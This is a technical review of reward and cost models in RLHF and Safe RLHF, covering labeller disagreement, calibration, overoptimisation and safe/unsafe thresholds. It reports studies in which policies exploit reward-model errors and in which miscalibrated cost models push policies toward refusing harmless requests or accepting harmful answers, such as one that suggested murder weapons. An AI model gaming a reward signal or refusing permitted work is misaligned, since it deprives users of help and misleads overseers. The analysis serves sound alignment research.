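Much of the disagreement between labellers is a matter of taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had labelled every pair of answers. In a sample of disagreements from one, MultiPref, 38% involved how long or detailed the answers were, 20% involved a choice between two refusals, and only 5% involved a choice between complying and refusing. Labellers can therefore agree that a model should refuse and still disagree about how. These shares don't give the rate of disagreement for each kind of pair, because they leave out the pairs on which people agreed.

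Developers can collect several labels for each pair, but this is expensive. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares ratings of text and audio, estimates that moderate reliability takes three or four raters per item and that good reliability would multiply the cost by nine.

How developers combine those labels matters too. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref and tested them on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. A model trained on majority votes gave its favoured answer a 66% chance of winning on average, compared with 58% for a model trained on every individual label. The favoured answer always has at least a 50% chance, so some excess over 50% is unavoidable. Majority voting made the excess larger, probably because it turns both a two-to-one vote and a unanimous vote into a single win.

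### When fine distinctions are useful

Later rounds exist partly to teach distinctions that early ones miss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, a reward model may learn a coarse preference for refusals or a particular format, but not subtle truthfulness. The invented poison example has the same problem, since a reward model could fit its labels by rewarding hedging alone.

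Early safety data can also be a poor guide to good answers. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 conversations labeled as the more harmless choice in Anthropic's red-teaming data. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. In 44.5%, the answer was harmless only because the model had failed, for example by producing nonsense or misunderstanding the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, though less so than the alternative.

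A reward model trained on these comparisons can learn that nonsense is better than abuse, but it has few opportunities to learn what a good refusal looks like. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that models trained on such data might learn to favour failed answers.

Bai and colleagues recognized that a policy could probably score very well on red-teaming prompts by replying "I can't answer that." They wanted something closer to a "hostage negotiator", which would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it. Both replies are safe, so comparing them is the most direct way to teach a reward model to prefer the explanation. For helpfulness, Bai and colleagues expected answers from later policies to help preference models learn "more subtle distinctions among high-quality responses".

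Users care about the differences between safe answers. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,840 ratings from 480 people who played users with either innocent or malicious motives. Partial compliance, which offers general information without usable details, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The researchers also tested five reward models and GPT-4o as a judge. These evaluators often gave partial compliance the lowest score of any refusal strategy, and several gave flat refusals the highest score when the motive was malicious. Good labels on pairs of safe answers could correct this mismatch between the evaluators' scores and users' reactions.

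Llama 2 provides some evidence that models can learn such distinctions. Touvron and colleagues found that making helpfulness comparisons 10% of the safety model's training data especially improved its accuracy on pairs in which both answers were safe. The model seems to have needed more examples of one safe answer being more useful than another.

Asking people which answer they like is not enough. Participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues liked full compliance best, even when playing someone with a malicious motive. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* found that some of the models whose answers clinicians liked most had negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy. Written guidelines, such as the refusal template from Han and colleagues, can give labellers a better basis for choosing.

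The guidelines also have to distinguish between prompts. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as an answer that is deliberately vague or incomplete. Such an answer may be appropriate for someone who wants to poison a relative, but not for someone who asks which cleaning products not to mix. If labellers prefer the vague answer in both cases, the reward model will learn to favour evasive answers to harmless questions, even though every answer it was trained on was safe.

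## Whether reward models stay calibrated on high-scoring answers

The second premise is that later rounds leave a reward model miscalibrated, especially on the high-scoring answers that policy training favours. There is good evidence that a fixed reward model often overrates a policy's answers once the policy moves away from the answers that people compared. It is much less clear whether a reward model retrained on later comparisons becomes worse calibrated. Most studies measure accuracy rather than calibration, and few concern safety.

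### Calibration, accuracy and robustness

Pairwise calibration is how closely a reward model's probabilities match labellers' choices, whereas accuracy is only how often the model scores the labellers' choice higher.

Suppose a reward model scores one answer three points above the other in each of 1,000 held-out pairs, which amounts to 95% confidence. Labellers agree with it on 800 pairs, so it is 80% accurate, which is good for this kind of task, but it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Multiplying all its scores by 0.46 would shrink each lead to about 1.4 points and the confidence to 80%. The model would then be calibrated on these pairs, with the same rankings and accuracy.

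Such overconfidence does not affect rejection sampling, which uses only the rankings. In policy training with a KL penalty, however, leaving the scores uncorrected has the same effect as cutting the penalty by more than half. Errors that vary by type of answer are harder to fix. If a reward model overstates only how much better refusals are than direct answers, no single multiplier will correct its scores, and the policy will refuse more often than the labels justify.

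A change that improves a reward model's accuracy can also distort its probabilities. Touvron and colleagues added a margin to the loss of Llama 2's helpfulness model, which required a wider gap between two answers' scores when labellers had called one "significantly better". With the larger margin, accuracy on those pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, but the scores split towards two extremes. The researchers suggested future work on calibration because PPO can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution.

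The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the pairs into bins by the model's confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs and $B_m$ is the set of pairs in bin $m$, for example those with confidence between 70% and 80%. The overconfident model above has an ECE of 0.15. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, warns that this measure depends on the choice of bins and can be substantially biased. A useless model can also have a low ECE. If a model gives every answer the same score, it predicts 50% for every pair, and it is perfectly calibrated if the answers appear in random order.

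A reward model can be well calibrated even when its accuracy is low. Llama 2's safety model ranked only 57% of safe-safe pairs correctly, but if it was also about 57% confident on those pairs, its confidence was appropriate. Touvron and colleagues did not publish its confidence by type of pair.

Neither property guarantees that scores stay reliable while training pushes the policy to raise them (robustness under optimisation). Suppose 1% of a policy's answers contain a flaw that the reward model scores above everything else. Only about 2% of random pairs include such an answer, so the flaw can add at most two percentage points to the calibration error. But rejection sampling with 16 answers per prompt will return a flawed answer for about 15% of prompts.

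### Why scores from different rounds are hard to compare

A rise in a reward model's scores from round to round is not a reliable way to track the problem, because comparisons fix only the differences between scores. Their overall level is arbitrary and can differ between prompts and between reward models. If a refusal scores 2 under the first round's model and 5 under the third's, that alone does not mean the third model rates it higher relative to other answers. To compare their preference models, Bai and colleagues subtracted each model's average score on several thousand held-out samples. This gives the models a common average, though their scores may still differ in scale or in level for particular prompts.

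The problem also arises within a single model. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They first looked for difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest average scores, but this gave them four times too many role-play and romance prompts, because long conversations scored lower regardless of answer quality. They switched to picking prompts whose answers varied most in score.

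This weakens one piece of evidence from Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues took falling scores across weekly batches as a sign that prompts were getting harder. But the average example in their last batch was also nearly twice as long as in their first, so length could account for some of the decline.

*InfAlign* (2024) reports that reward models are "typically miscalibrated", but it uses the word in a different sense, in which a calibrated score matches an answer's rank among the policy's own answers to the same prompt. For 10 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with 100 answers each, scores and ranks disagreed on most prompts, by amounts that varied from prompt to prompt. A reward model like this could still predict labellers' choices well, but the result shows that the same score can belong to an excellent answer to one prompt and an average answer to another.

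### What Anthropic found in 2022

In an early account of the problem, Bai and colleagues plotted how often crowdworkers chose the answer that a preference model scored higher against the gap between the two answers' scores. Preference models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the Bradley-Terry curve closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and red-teaming data were slightly underconfident, meaning that crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring answer a little more often than the scores implied.

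That error is mild underconfidence, whereas overconfidence would mislead a policy. However, the test pairs came from the same data as the training pairs, and Bai and colleagues cautioned that the result held only within the range of scores they had tested.

They also kept only the pairs in which both answers scored above some threshold. As they raised the threshold, accuracy fell. They gave three possible causes:

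- Telling two sophisticated answers apart may take more skill.
- The training data contained few answers of such high quality.
- Two answers that both score highly will have similar scores, so the choice between them is closer.

The last cause alone could produce a large drop. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, and the two answers in each pair are drawn independently. The model would rank nearly 73% of all pairs correctly but only about 60% of the pairs in which both answers score in the top tenth, even though its probabilities are right in both groups.

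Later in the paper, Bai and colleagues describe their preference models as "progressively less calibrated" at higher scores. The calibration plot they cite does not show this, because it sorts pairs by the gap between the two scores, regardless of how high both are. The threshold plot does sort pairs by how high the scores are, but it measures accuracy rather than calibration. Their explanation is that there is too little data at the top of the range. This is reasonable, but they inferred the loss of calibration without measuring it directly.

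#### The split-half experiment

Bai and colleagues have stronger evidence on robustness. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained policies against the first model and scored the results with the second, which had no influence on the training.

The two preference models agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training scored the policy higher than the other did, because the policy had begun to exploit errors peculiar to one half of the data. Larger preference models were more robust to this than smaller ones.

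This comparison probably understates the problem. Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers and covered answers from the same models, so both preference models could make the same mistake, such as scoring confident errors too highly, and the comparison would not reveal it. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this.

The experiment also supports a narrower claim than the premise, because the failure happened within a single round, with fixed preference models and unchanged labels. It shows why developers should distrust an old reward model's scores for a policy that has changed a lot. It cannot show whether new comparisons between safer answers would make the next reward model better or worse.

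#### Predicted and actual preferences

For their online models, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy from different stages of training. They converted both the crowdworkers' choices and the preference model's scores to Elo, the rating system used in chess. One point of preference model score equals about 174 Elo points. The preference model clearly overestimated how much the policy had improved.

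Much of the gap arose because the training and test conversations differed. During training, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had produced, while in the crowdworker tests the snapshots wrote every reply. When the researchers scored the test conversations instead, the preference model's estimate moved considerably closer to the crowdworkers' judgments. Using only the model's rankings and ignoring the size of the score differences made little further difference.

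A distribution shift therefore explains a significant part of the failure, though the paper gives no percentage. Some of that shift was in the prompts, because each new prompt includes the earlier replies. The comparisons measured helpfulness, so they don't show whether the safety scores were as inflated. The safety scores were more likely to be unreliable, because the policy's harmlessness scores were already near the edge of the range in the data.

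#### A more reassuring result from Llama 2

Touvron and colleagues asked three annotators to rate individual answers on a seven-point scale, then compared the ratings with the reward models' scores. Average scores rose with the ratings for both helpfulness and safety, and the researchers called the models "well calibrated" overall.

This is useful evidence that the scores followed quality, and it covers safety, which most of the Anthropic tests did not. But it doesn't test pairwise calibration, because average scores can rise steadily with human ratings even if the score gap between every pair of answers is twice as large as it should be.

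The researchers also checked whether their own reward models diverged from a more general one trained on public data. They found no divergence, and thought that regularly updating the models might have prevented it. When GPT-4 judged the answers, Llama 2's advantage over ChatGPT was smaller than under Meta's reward models, though the final version still won more than 60% of the time.

### When higher scores stop meaning better answers

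Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave overoptimisation its standard description in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgments at every stage of training would have cost too much, they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled the comparisons that trained smaller proxy models, then graded the policies trained against those proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score roughly followed

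$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses the same arrangement of gold and proxy models to study repeated rounds.

One explanation is that a reward model's approximation of human preferences fits only the answers it was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) formalizes this. If the model cannot represent human preferences exactly, training finds the best approximation for answers from the original policy. A new policy gives different answers, for which a different approximation would be best. Even unlimited labels on the old answers would not close the gap between the two approximations.

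Suppose labellers like an answer with one or two warnings but dislike one with five. A reward model is trained only on answers with at most two warnings, and it can only add or subtract a fixed amount per warning. It will learn to raise the score for each one, and it may be accurate and well calibrated on those answers. A policy trained to increase that score will then keep adding warnings, well past the number that people want.

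Overoptimisation has also happened in a deployed product. The 12th version of Meta's character models had a 70.7% win rate against its predecessor on the reward signal for user traffic, but only 43.7% on the signal for internal traffic. In a week-long test with real users, one measure of engagement was flat and the other fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to pushing the policy into a region where the reward model was unreliable. For later versions they tried to keep the win rate below 65%, and engagement improved again. The disagreement between the two reward signals was a useful warning here, as in the split-half experiment, although a high win rate can also reflect real improvement.

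### More direct tests of calibration under shift

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured how calibration changes when the answers change. They tested a small open reward model on English summaries, then on versions with the source texts, the summaries or both translated into French, German and Spanish.

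Translating only the source texts, which served as prompts, lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 70.3% and reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 14.5% to 10.8%. Translating only the summaries, which served as answers, lowered accuracy to 65.7% and raised ECE to 20.0%. Changing the answers therefore did more damage than changing the prompts. This is worrying for repeated rounds because training a policy directly changes its answers.

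The researchers also inserted, deleted and replaced random words in the summaries. With moderate damage, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With severe damage, confidence fell too, and the model was better calibrated than on the original text. Answers from a policy in its next round are probably closer to the moderate case, since they are still fluent and on topic. But a safer refusal is very different from a translated or scrambled summary, so these figures can't be used to predict how large the effect would be in safety training.

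*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a newer experiment, offers contrary evidence. A judge calibrated on other models' answers provided the reward for a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, while the policy's answers changed during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked all 25,600 answers in each run against an answer key. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true rate of correct answers. The judge's probabilities tracked the truth about twice as closely as a standard judge's.

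Policy shift therefore does not always destroy calibration, but the conditions here were favourable. The tasks had correct answers, whereas there is no answer key for how much caution a response about cleaning products should contain. Also, 100 steps may be too few for a policy to find a judge's worst mistakes.

Developers can also correct a model's confidence after training. One method, Platt scaling, fits a multiplier and an offset to the score differences, much like the factor of 0.46 in the earlier example. *WildReward* (2026) reports an average gap of less than 3% between confidence and accuracy after Platt scaling. This shows that rankings were more reliable when score differences were larger, but not that the raw scores, which policy training normally uses, were calibrated.

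A correction fitted in one round may fail in the next. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* notes that reweighting old data can compensate for a shift only if people still judge the same answer in the same way and the old data covers the kinds of answer that now appear. If the policy has learned a new style of refusal, the second condition fails because the old data contains no examples of that style to reweight.

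*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a practical check. Even when the prompts stay the same, a new policy may write in a style that the judge overrates, so a given score no longer corresponds to the same quality. Developers can collect some trusted labels on the new policy's answers and test whether

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[Y - f(S,X)\big] = 0$$

where $\pi'$ is the new policy, $Y$ is the true quality, and $f(S,X)$ is the quality predicted from the judge's score $S$ and other information $X$. If the average error is not zero, the old calibration no longer applies.

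In safety training, developers would want to run this check separately for refusals, hedged answers and direct answers. A judge might overrate refusals of harmless questions by 0.1 and underrate direct answers to them by 0.1. With equal numbers of each, the average error would be zero, and a combined check would miss the bias that leads to overrefusal.

A reward model's accuracy can also depend on which answers it is tested on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports accuracy separately for answers from the policy about to be trained and for answers from a public dataset, since a model may do well on one and poorly on the other. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that the implicit scores used in DPO perform worse than a separate reward model when the wording of answers changes, but about as well or better when the subject changes.

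#### Refusals and hedged answers

Bai and colleagues' preference models scored 86% on a set of comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In their three worst errors, they confidently rated a detailed but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. In one, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the model strongly preferred an explanation with the wrong number of electors to a reply suggesting a web search. People had written that explanation, whereas the training data contained only model-written answers, which may explain the error.

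These errors would train a policy to hedge less. The reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested often erred toward caution instead, scoring flat refusals above partial compliance. A shift in the data could therefore make the policy too cautious or not cautious enough, depending on which answers the reward model overrates.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect on borderline prompts. It compares ordinary PPO, which uses a fixed reward model, with a version that keeps adapting the reward model to the current policy's answers. The adaptive version produced a policy with higher true reward, including on XSTest, a set of prompts designed to expose overrefusal. This suggests that training against an outdated reward model produces a worse policy. But the study measured the policy's reward, which doesn't show whether the reward model's probabilities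 were wrong or whether the gain came from fewer refusals.

### A test that could settle the question

A reward model may do worse on recent comparisons because the comparisons are harder or because the model is worse. Developers can separate these explanations by keeping the reward model from every round and testing each one on held-out pairs from every round. Nie and colleagues published a table of such results for their character models. It gives the accuracy of four reward models, each trained on all the data up to its date, on four batches of comparisons from 2024. For each comparison, annotators chose the more engaging reply in an existing conversation.

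| Reward model | September pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model's accuracy fell by 15 points on the next batch. On comparisons from live chats between annotators and the characters, the older models did even worse on later batches, with accuracy of 50% to 55%, which is close to guessing.

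The December model, however, did about equally well on all four batches, so the later pairs were not inherently harder. It also did slightly better on the September pairs than the September model had. In this project, retraining brought the reward model up to date without making it worse on old comparisons. Nie and colleagues partly credit their consistent annotation guidelines for this. Some of the large jump in accuracy on each new batch may reflect quirks of that batch, as well as changes in the policy.

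These results concern engagement, and they measure accuracy but not calibration. In safety training, the mix of pairs changes too, so the table would need separate accuracy and calibration figures for mixed, safe-safe and unsafe-unsafe pairs, with a further breakdown for pairs in which both answers score highly. If every model did worse on the third round's safe-safe pairs, those pairs would be harder. If the third model did worse than the first on the first round's mixed pairs, retraining would have made it less able to identify harm. The premise would be most clearly supported if the third model were more overconfident than the first on the same high-scoring pairs.

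Each test pair would need several labels, because noisy single labels can hide an improvement. When Nie and colleagues tested one reward model on pairs with a single label, its accuracy was 59.0% both before and after training. On pairs where three annotators agreed, it rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. Measuring calibration only on agreed pairs would be misleading, though, because it would leave out the close calls on which a good model should be unsure.

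There should be enough data. A tenth of the mixed pairs in the third round of *Safe RLHF* would be about 370, enough to measure an accuracy of 94% with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points.

No safety project appears to have published such a table. Bai and colleagues gave accuracies for their three stages of data, which would fill a single row, for their final model. Touvron and colleagues had most of what they needed, including held-out comparisons from every weekly batch and a series of reward models, but reported the results only for all the batches combined.

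## The cost model's line between safe and unsafe

A reward model has to rank answers correctly and space their scores sensibly. A cost model must also put zero in the right place, because Safe RLHF treats answers with a positive cost as unsafe and those with a negative cost as safe. The second premise could therefore hold for cost models in an extra way, since later rounds could shift the line between safe and unsafe without changing the ranking.

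### How training sets the zero

Dai and colleagues trained their cost model with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(C) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w\,C(x,y_w)) + \log\sigma(s_l\,C(x,y_l))\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the *more harmful* answer in the pair. The sign $s$ is +1 for an answer that labellers marked unsafe and −1 for one they marked safe. The first expectation is the usual ranking loss applied to harm, and on its own it leaves the zero point of the cost scale arbitrary. The second expectation sets the zero point by penalising the cost model when it gives an unsafe answer a negative cost or a safe answer a positive one.

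Dai and colleagues derive these label terms from an imagined answer $y_0$ that lies exactly on the line and has a cost of zero. Marking an answer unsafe amounts to judging it more harmful than $y_0$, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of that judgment:

$$P(y \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(C(x,y) - 0\big) = \sigma\big(C(x,y)\big)$$

A cost of 2 therefore means an 88% chance of an unsafe label, a cost of 0 means 50%, and a cost of −3 means 5%. Nobody has to write $y_0$, because only its cost enters the formula. We can test the model's calibration by checking whether labellers mark about 27% of answers with a cost of −1 as unsafe.

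When both answers in a pair are labelled safe, the ranking term raises the cost of the more harmful one, while its label lowers it. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the ranking term can outweigh the label. In their example, one safe answer has a cost of −0.9, and labellers consistently rank a second safe answer as more harmful. Five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels. At that ratio, the second answer's cost settles at about +0.1, on the unsafe side, despite its safe label.

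The published loss, however, counts an answer's label once for every pair that includes the answer, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. With equal counts, the second answer's cost would settle at −0.45. If a model could set each cost freely, the ranking term would pull safe answers towards the line but not across it. Real cost models can't set each cost freely, because what they learn from one answer affects their scores for others. If labellers often rank safe answers that mention poison as slightly more harmful than safe answers that don't, the model may raise the cost of any answer that mentions poison, including some that belong below zero. Later rounds contain more safe-safe pairs, so this effect has more chances to occur.

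### From costs to policy training

Ideally, every answer the policy could give would have a cost of zero or less. *Safe RLHF* relaxes this to a limit on the average, because, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains, a constraint on every possible response is hard to solve with neural networks. The relaxed problem is:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

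The constant $d$ adds a safety margin. Dai and colleagues set it to 0 in the first round and 3 in the next two, so in the later rounds the average cost had to be −3 or lower.

The multiplier $\lambda$ turns the limit into a penalty, so that policy training in effect raises $R - \lambda C$. After each step, $\lambda$ changes according to

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

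where the researchers estimate $J_C$ from a moving average of recent costs, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of the change. With the later rounds' $\alpha$ of 0.04 and a $\lambda$ of 1, an average cost two points over the limit raises $\lambda$ to 1.08, and one two points under lowers it to 0.92. The change also depends on $\lambda$ itself. At 0.1, the same two-point excess raises it by less than 1%, so a multiplier that has fallen very low recovers slowly.

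Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal but worsened the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the multiplier.

An error in the zero affects the policy through the multiplier. If the cost model overstates every cost by two points, the differences between answers stay the same, so for any given $\lambda$ the policy favours the same answers. But the average cost also comes out two points too high, so $\lambda$ rises, or falls more slowly, and the policy gives up more helpfulness for safety. An error that affects only some answers immediately changes which ones the policy favours.

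### How one kind of error can cause refusals or harm

This example uses three invented answers to the question about which cleaning products are dangerous to combine: a refusal, a careful and useful list, and a crime novel scene in which a character makes a toxic gas step by step. The cost model's training data contains few answers in the style of the last one. With a multiplier of 1, an answer's score is its reward minus its cost.

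| Answer | Reward | True cost | Score | Mistaken cost | Score with the mistake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusal | −1 | −3 | 2 | none | 2 |
| Careful, useful list | 2 | −1 | 3 | +1 | 1 |
| Harmful scene | 3 | 4 | −1 | −0.5 | 3.5 |

With the true costs, the useful list ranks first. If the cost model gives the list a cost of +1, the refusal ranks first, and training makes the policy refuse more. If the model gives the scene a cost of −0.5, the scene ranks first, and training makes the policy more harmful. Each error puts an answer on the wrong side of zero. Both errors can happen in the same round, on different prompts, so the policy can become both more cautious and more harmful.

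When red-teamers asked the policy from the first round of *Safe RLHF* for the ideal murder weapon, it declined at the start and end of its answer but suggested a small concealed knife or a semiautomatic gun in between. A cost model that relies too much on the wording of refusals could give such an answer a low cost.

A refusal can also outscore another safe answer when every cost is correct, because the objective keeps rewarding lower costs even among safe answers. In the example, the refusal scores $-1+3\lambda$ and the list scores $2+\lambda$, so the refusal scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.5. An overstated average cost could raise $\lambda$ above 1.5, and the policy would then refuse prompts on which the cost model had ranked every answer correctly.

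### Accuracy over three rounds

Dai and colleagues published two accuracies for each round's cost model and for the unified one. The last row of the table is calculated from the pair counts given earlier.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answers correctly classified as safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |
| Pairs ranked correctly by harm | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
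| Accuracy from calling every answer safe | 49% | 70% | 89% | n/a |

At first sight, the results match the premise's prediction. Ranking accuracy barely moved, while the share of answers on the wrong side of zero rose from 4.4% to 15.5% and then stayed high.

But each round had its own test set, and red-teaming prompts were added in the second, so the later models may have been tested on harder answers. The researchers also changed the training by adding a small penalty on large costs, which pulls all costs towards zero. The share of safe-safe pairs rose equally in the second and third rounds, yet classification accuracy fell only in the second, so the rise doesn't explain the fall well.

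The first-round figure may also be too high. Ji and colleagues report the same 95.62% in *BeaverTails*, and the same reward model accuracy, so the two papers probably describe the same test. The test used a tenth of a dataset in which one person had labelled each answer. In the larger *BeaverTails* dataset, labellers agreed on whether an answer was safe 81.68% of the time. With that much disagreement, even a perfect model could match only about 90% of single labels. The smaller dataset may have had cleaner labels, or the test may have included answers from the training data, since each answer appeared in two pairs on average and the split could have separated them. Either way, part of the fall from 96% to 85% may be due to the first figure being unrealistically high.

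The last row supports the premise better. By the third round, so few answers were unsafe that calling all of them safe would have been right 89% of the time, and the cost model did worse than that. This is only possible if the safe answers it marked unsafe outnumbered the unsafe answers it caught, so labellers had judged more than half of the answers with positive costs to be safe. The calculation assumes that the test answers had the same mix of safe and unsafe as the round's pairs, and a test set with more unsafe answers would weaken it.

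None of these figures measures calibration. Measuring it would require comparing, for each round, the costs the cost model assigns to held-out answers with the share of those answers that labellers marked unsafe, especially for costs near zero.

### Thresholds in Llama 2

Meta's researchers faced a similar problem with Llama 2's safety reward model, which gives safer answers higher scores. They added a loss term to separate safe from unsafe answers. It barely changed how well the model ranked pairs, but it raised the share of unsafe answers the model caught from 73.0% to 90.4%, with a cutoff of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

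For policy training, the researchers chose a much lower cutoff of 0.15. If an answer scored below the cutoff or its prompt was tagged as risky, its reward was its safety score. Otherwise, its reward was its helpfulness score. On the safety test set, 89% of the answers below the cutoff were unsafe (precision), but only 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it (recall). An unsafe answer that the cutoff missed could still receive a high reward for being helpful if its prompt wasn't tagged.

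Precision depends on how common unsafe answers are. They made up 44% of Llama 2's safety data, and if the test set had the same mix, the cutoff wrongly flagged about 5% of safe answers. If the detection rates stayed fixed while the policy improved, precision would fall to 56% with 11% of answers unsafe, as in the third round of *Safe RLHF*. At the final policy's 2.45%, it would be about 21%, so roughly four out of five answers flagged and penalized would be safe. A stricter cutoff could restore some precision but would miss more unsafe answers.

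### A harsher test of the Safe RLHF cost model

Pandit and colleagues tested the *Safe RLHF* cost model on its own policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. The model marked only 94 of the answers safe. Human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe, so the model marked more than 600 safe answers unsafe. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the cost model rates advice to call a locksmith as unsafe. The researchers attribute such errors to the model's sensitivity to words such as "lock picking" and "dangerous".

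XSTest mixes harmless prompts that look dangerous with harmful ones. Based on the cost model's verdicts, the policy handled 7% of these prompts correctly, compared with 89% based on human verdicts on the same answers.

These results point towards overrefusal, but the size of the error is hard to believe. The cost model accepted only 14 refusals of harmful prompts, while people accepted 179, even though its training should have taught it to score refusals lowest. Keywords may explain some of this gap, but so could a mistake in how the researchers converted costs into verdicts.

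Pandit and colleagues replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 individually labelled answers, so rankings no longer affect where the line falls. Earlier experiments suggest that training without rankings makes the policy less harmless. When Ji and colleagues used classifiers to supply the cost, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to Alpaca-7B on harmlessness in at most 64.50% of comparisons, against 82.57% with a cost model trained on rankings as well. Unlike safe-or-unsafe labels, rankings show which of two unsafe answers is worse. Human judges did prefer Pandit and colleagues' policy to *Safe RLHF*'s on harmlessness, by about 59% to 41% with ties split evenly, but the researchers had also changed the penalty, so the improvement may not be due to the classifier.

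### Newer ways to enforce the limit

A limit on the average cost lets very safe answers offset dangerous ones. Nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +15 average −3, which would have satisfied the limit in the later rounds. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation" and replaces each cost with $\max(C, 0)$, so that only answers with a cost above zero count toward the limit. Late in its training runs, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under the new method.

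In the worked example, this change would remove the refusal's credit for having a cost far below zero, so with correct costs the useful list would score higher than the refusal whatever the multiplier. Even with a mistaken cost of +1, the list would score lower only if $\lambda$ exceeded 3. The harmful scene, with its mistaken cost of −0.5, would receive no penalty. Rectified costs therefore make the exact position of zero more important.

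Pandit and colleagues apply the same idea to the average cost, with a fixed multiplier. When they set the multiplier to 30, their own cost model classified every answer they tested as safe, but helpfulness dropped significantly because the penalty also suppressed useful answers close to the line between safe and unsafe.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address uncertainty about the average cost. During training they add a margin based on how widely costs vary. They then test the finished policy on held-out prompts and reject it if the upper confidence bound on its average cost is over the limit. In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, no policy that was unsafe by the learned cost passed the test. The test accounts for the risk of sampling too few answers, but it assumes that the prompts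 will not change. If the cost model underrates a new style of harmful answer, more samples only tighten the bound around an average that is too low. They also trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the label terms, so nothing in its training makes a cost of zero match the labellers' line between safe and unsafe.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, a follow-up by Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), compares the whole range of a policy's costs with those of a reference policy, and can give extra weight to the worst answers. A constant error in the cost model cancels out of this comparison, so the training constraint doesn't depend on the model placing zero correctly. The version that concentrated on the worst answers produced 97% safe answers, against 93% for Safe RLHF, but these were judged by the same cost model used in training. When GPT-4o-mini judged answers to HarmBench,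 a separate set of harmful prompts, that version won 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. It was also less helpful. The experiments covered only one round. If each round's policy became the reference for the next, the constraint would keep requiring lower costs even when the policy was already safe, which could favour refusals.

Other recent work does not change the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the language model frozen and balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer. This might let developers correct a misplaced line between safe and unsafe without retraining the policy. *CleanRM* (2026) corrects noisy labels before they distort the scoring model. With reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, it raised one policy's score on a safety benchmark by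 79.5% compared with training on the uncorrected labels. That gain does not show that the corrected model draws the line more accurately for harmless requests, because a safety score can also rise when a policy refuses more often.
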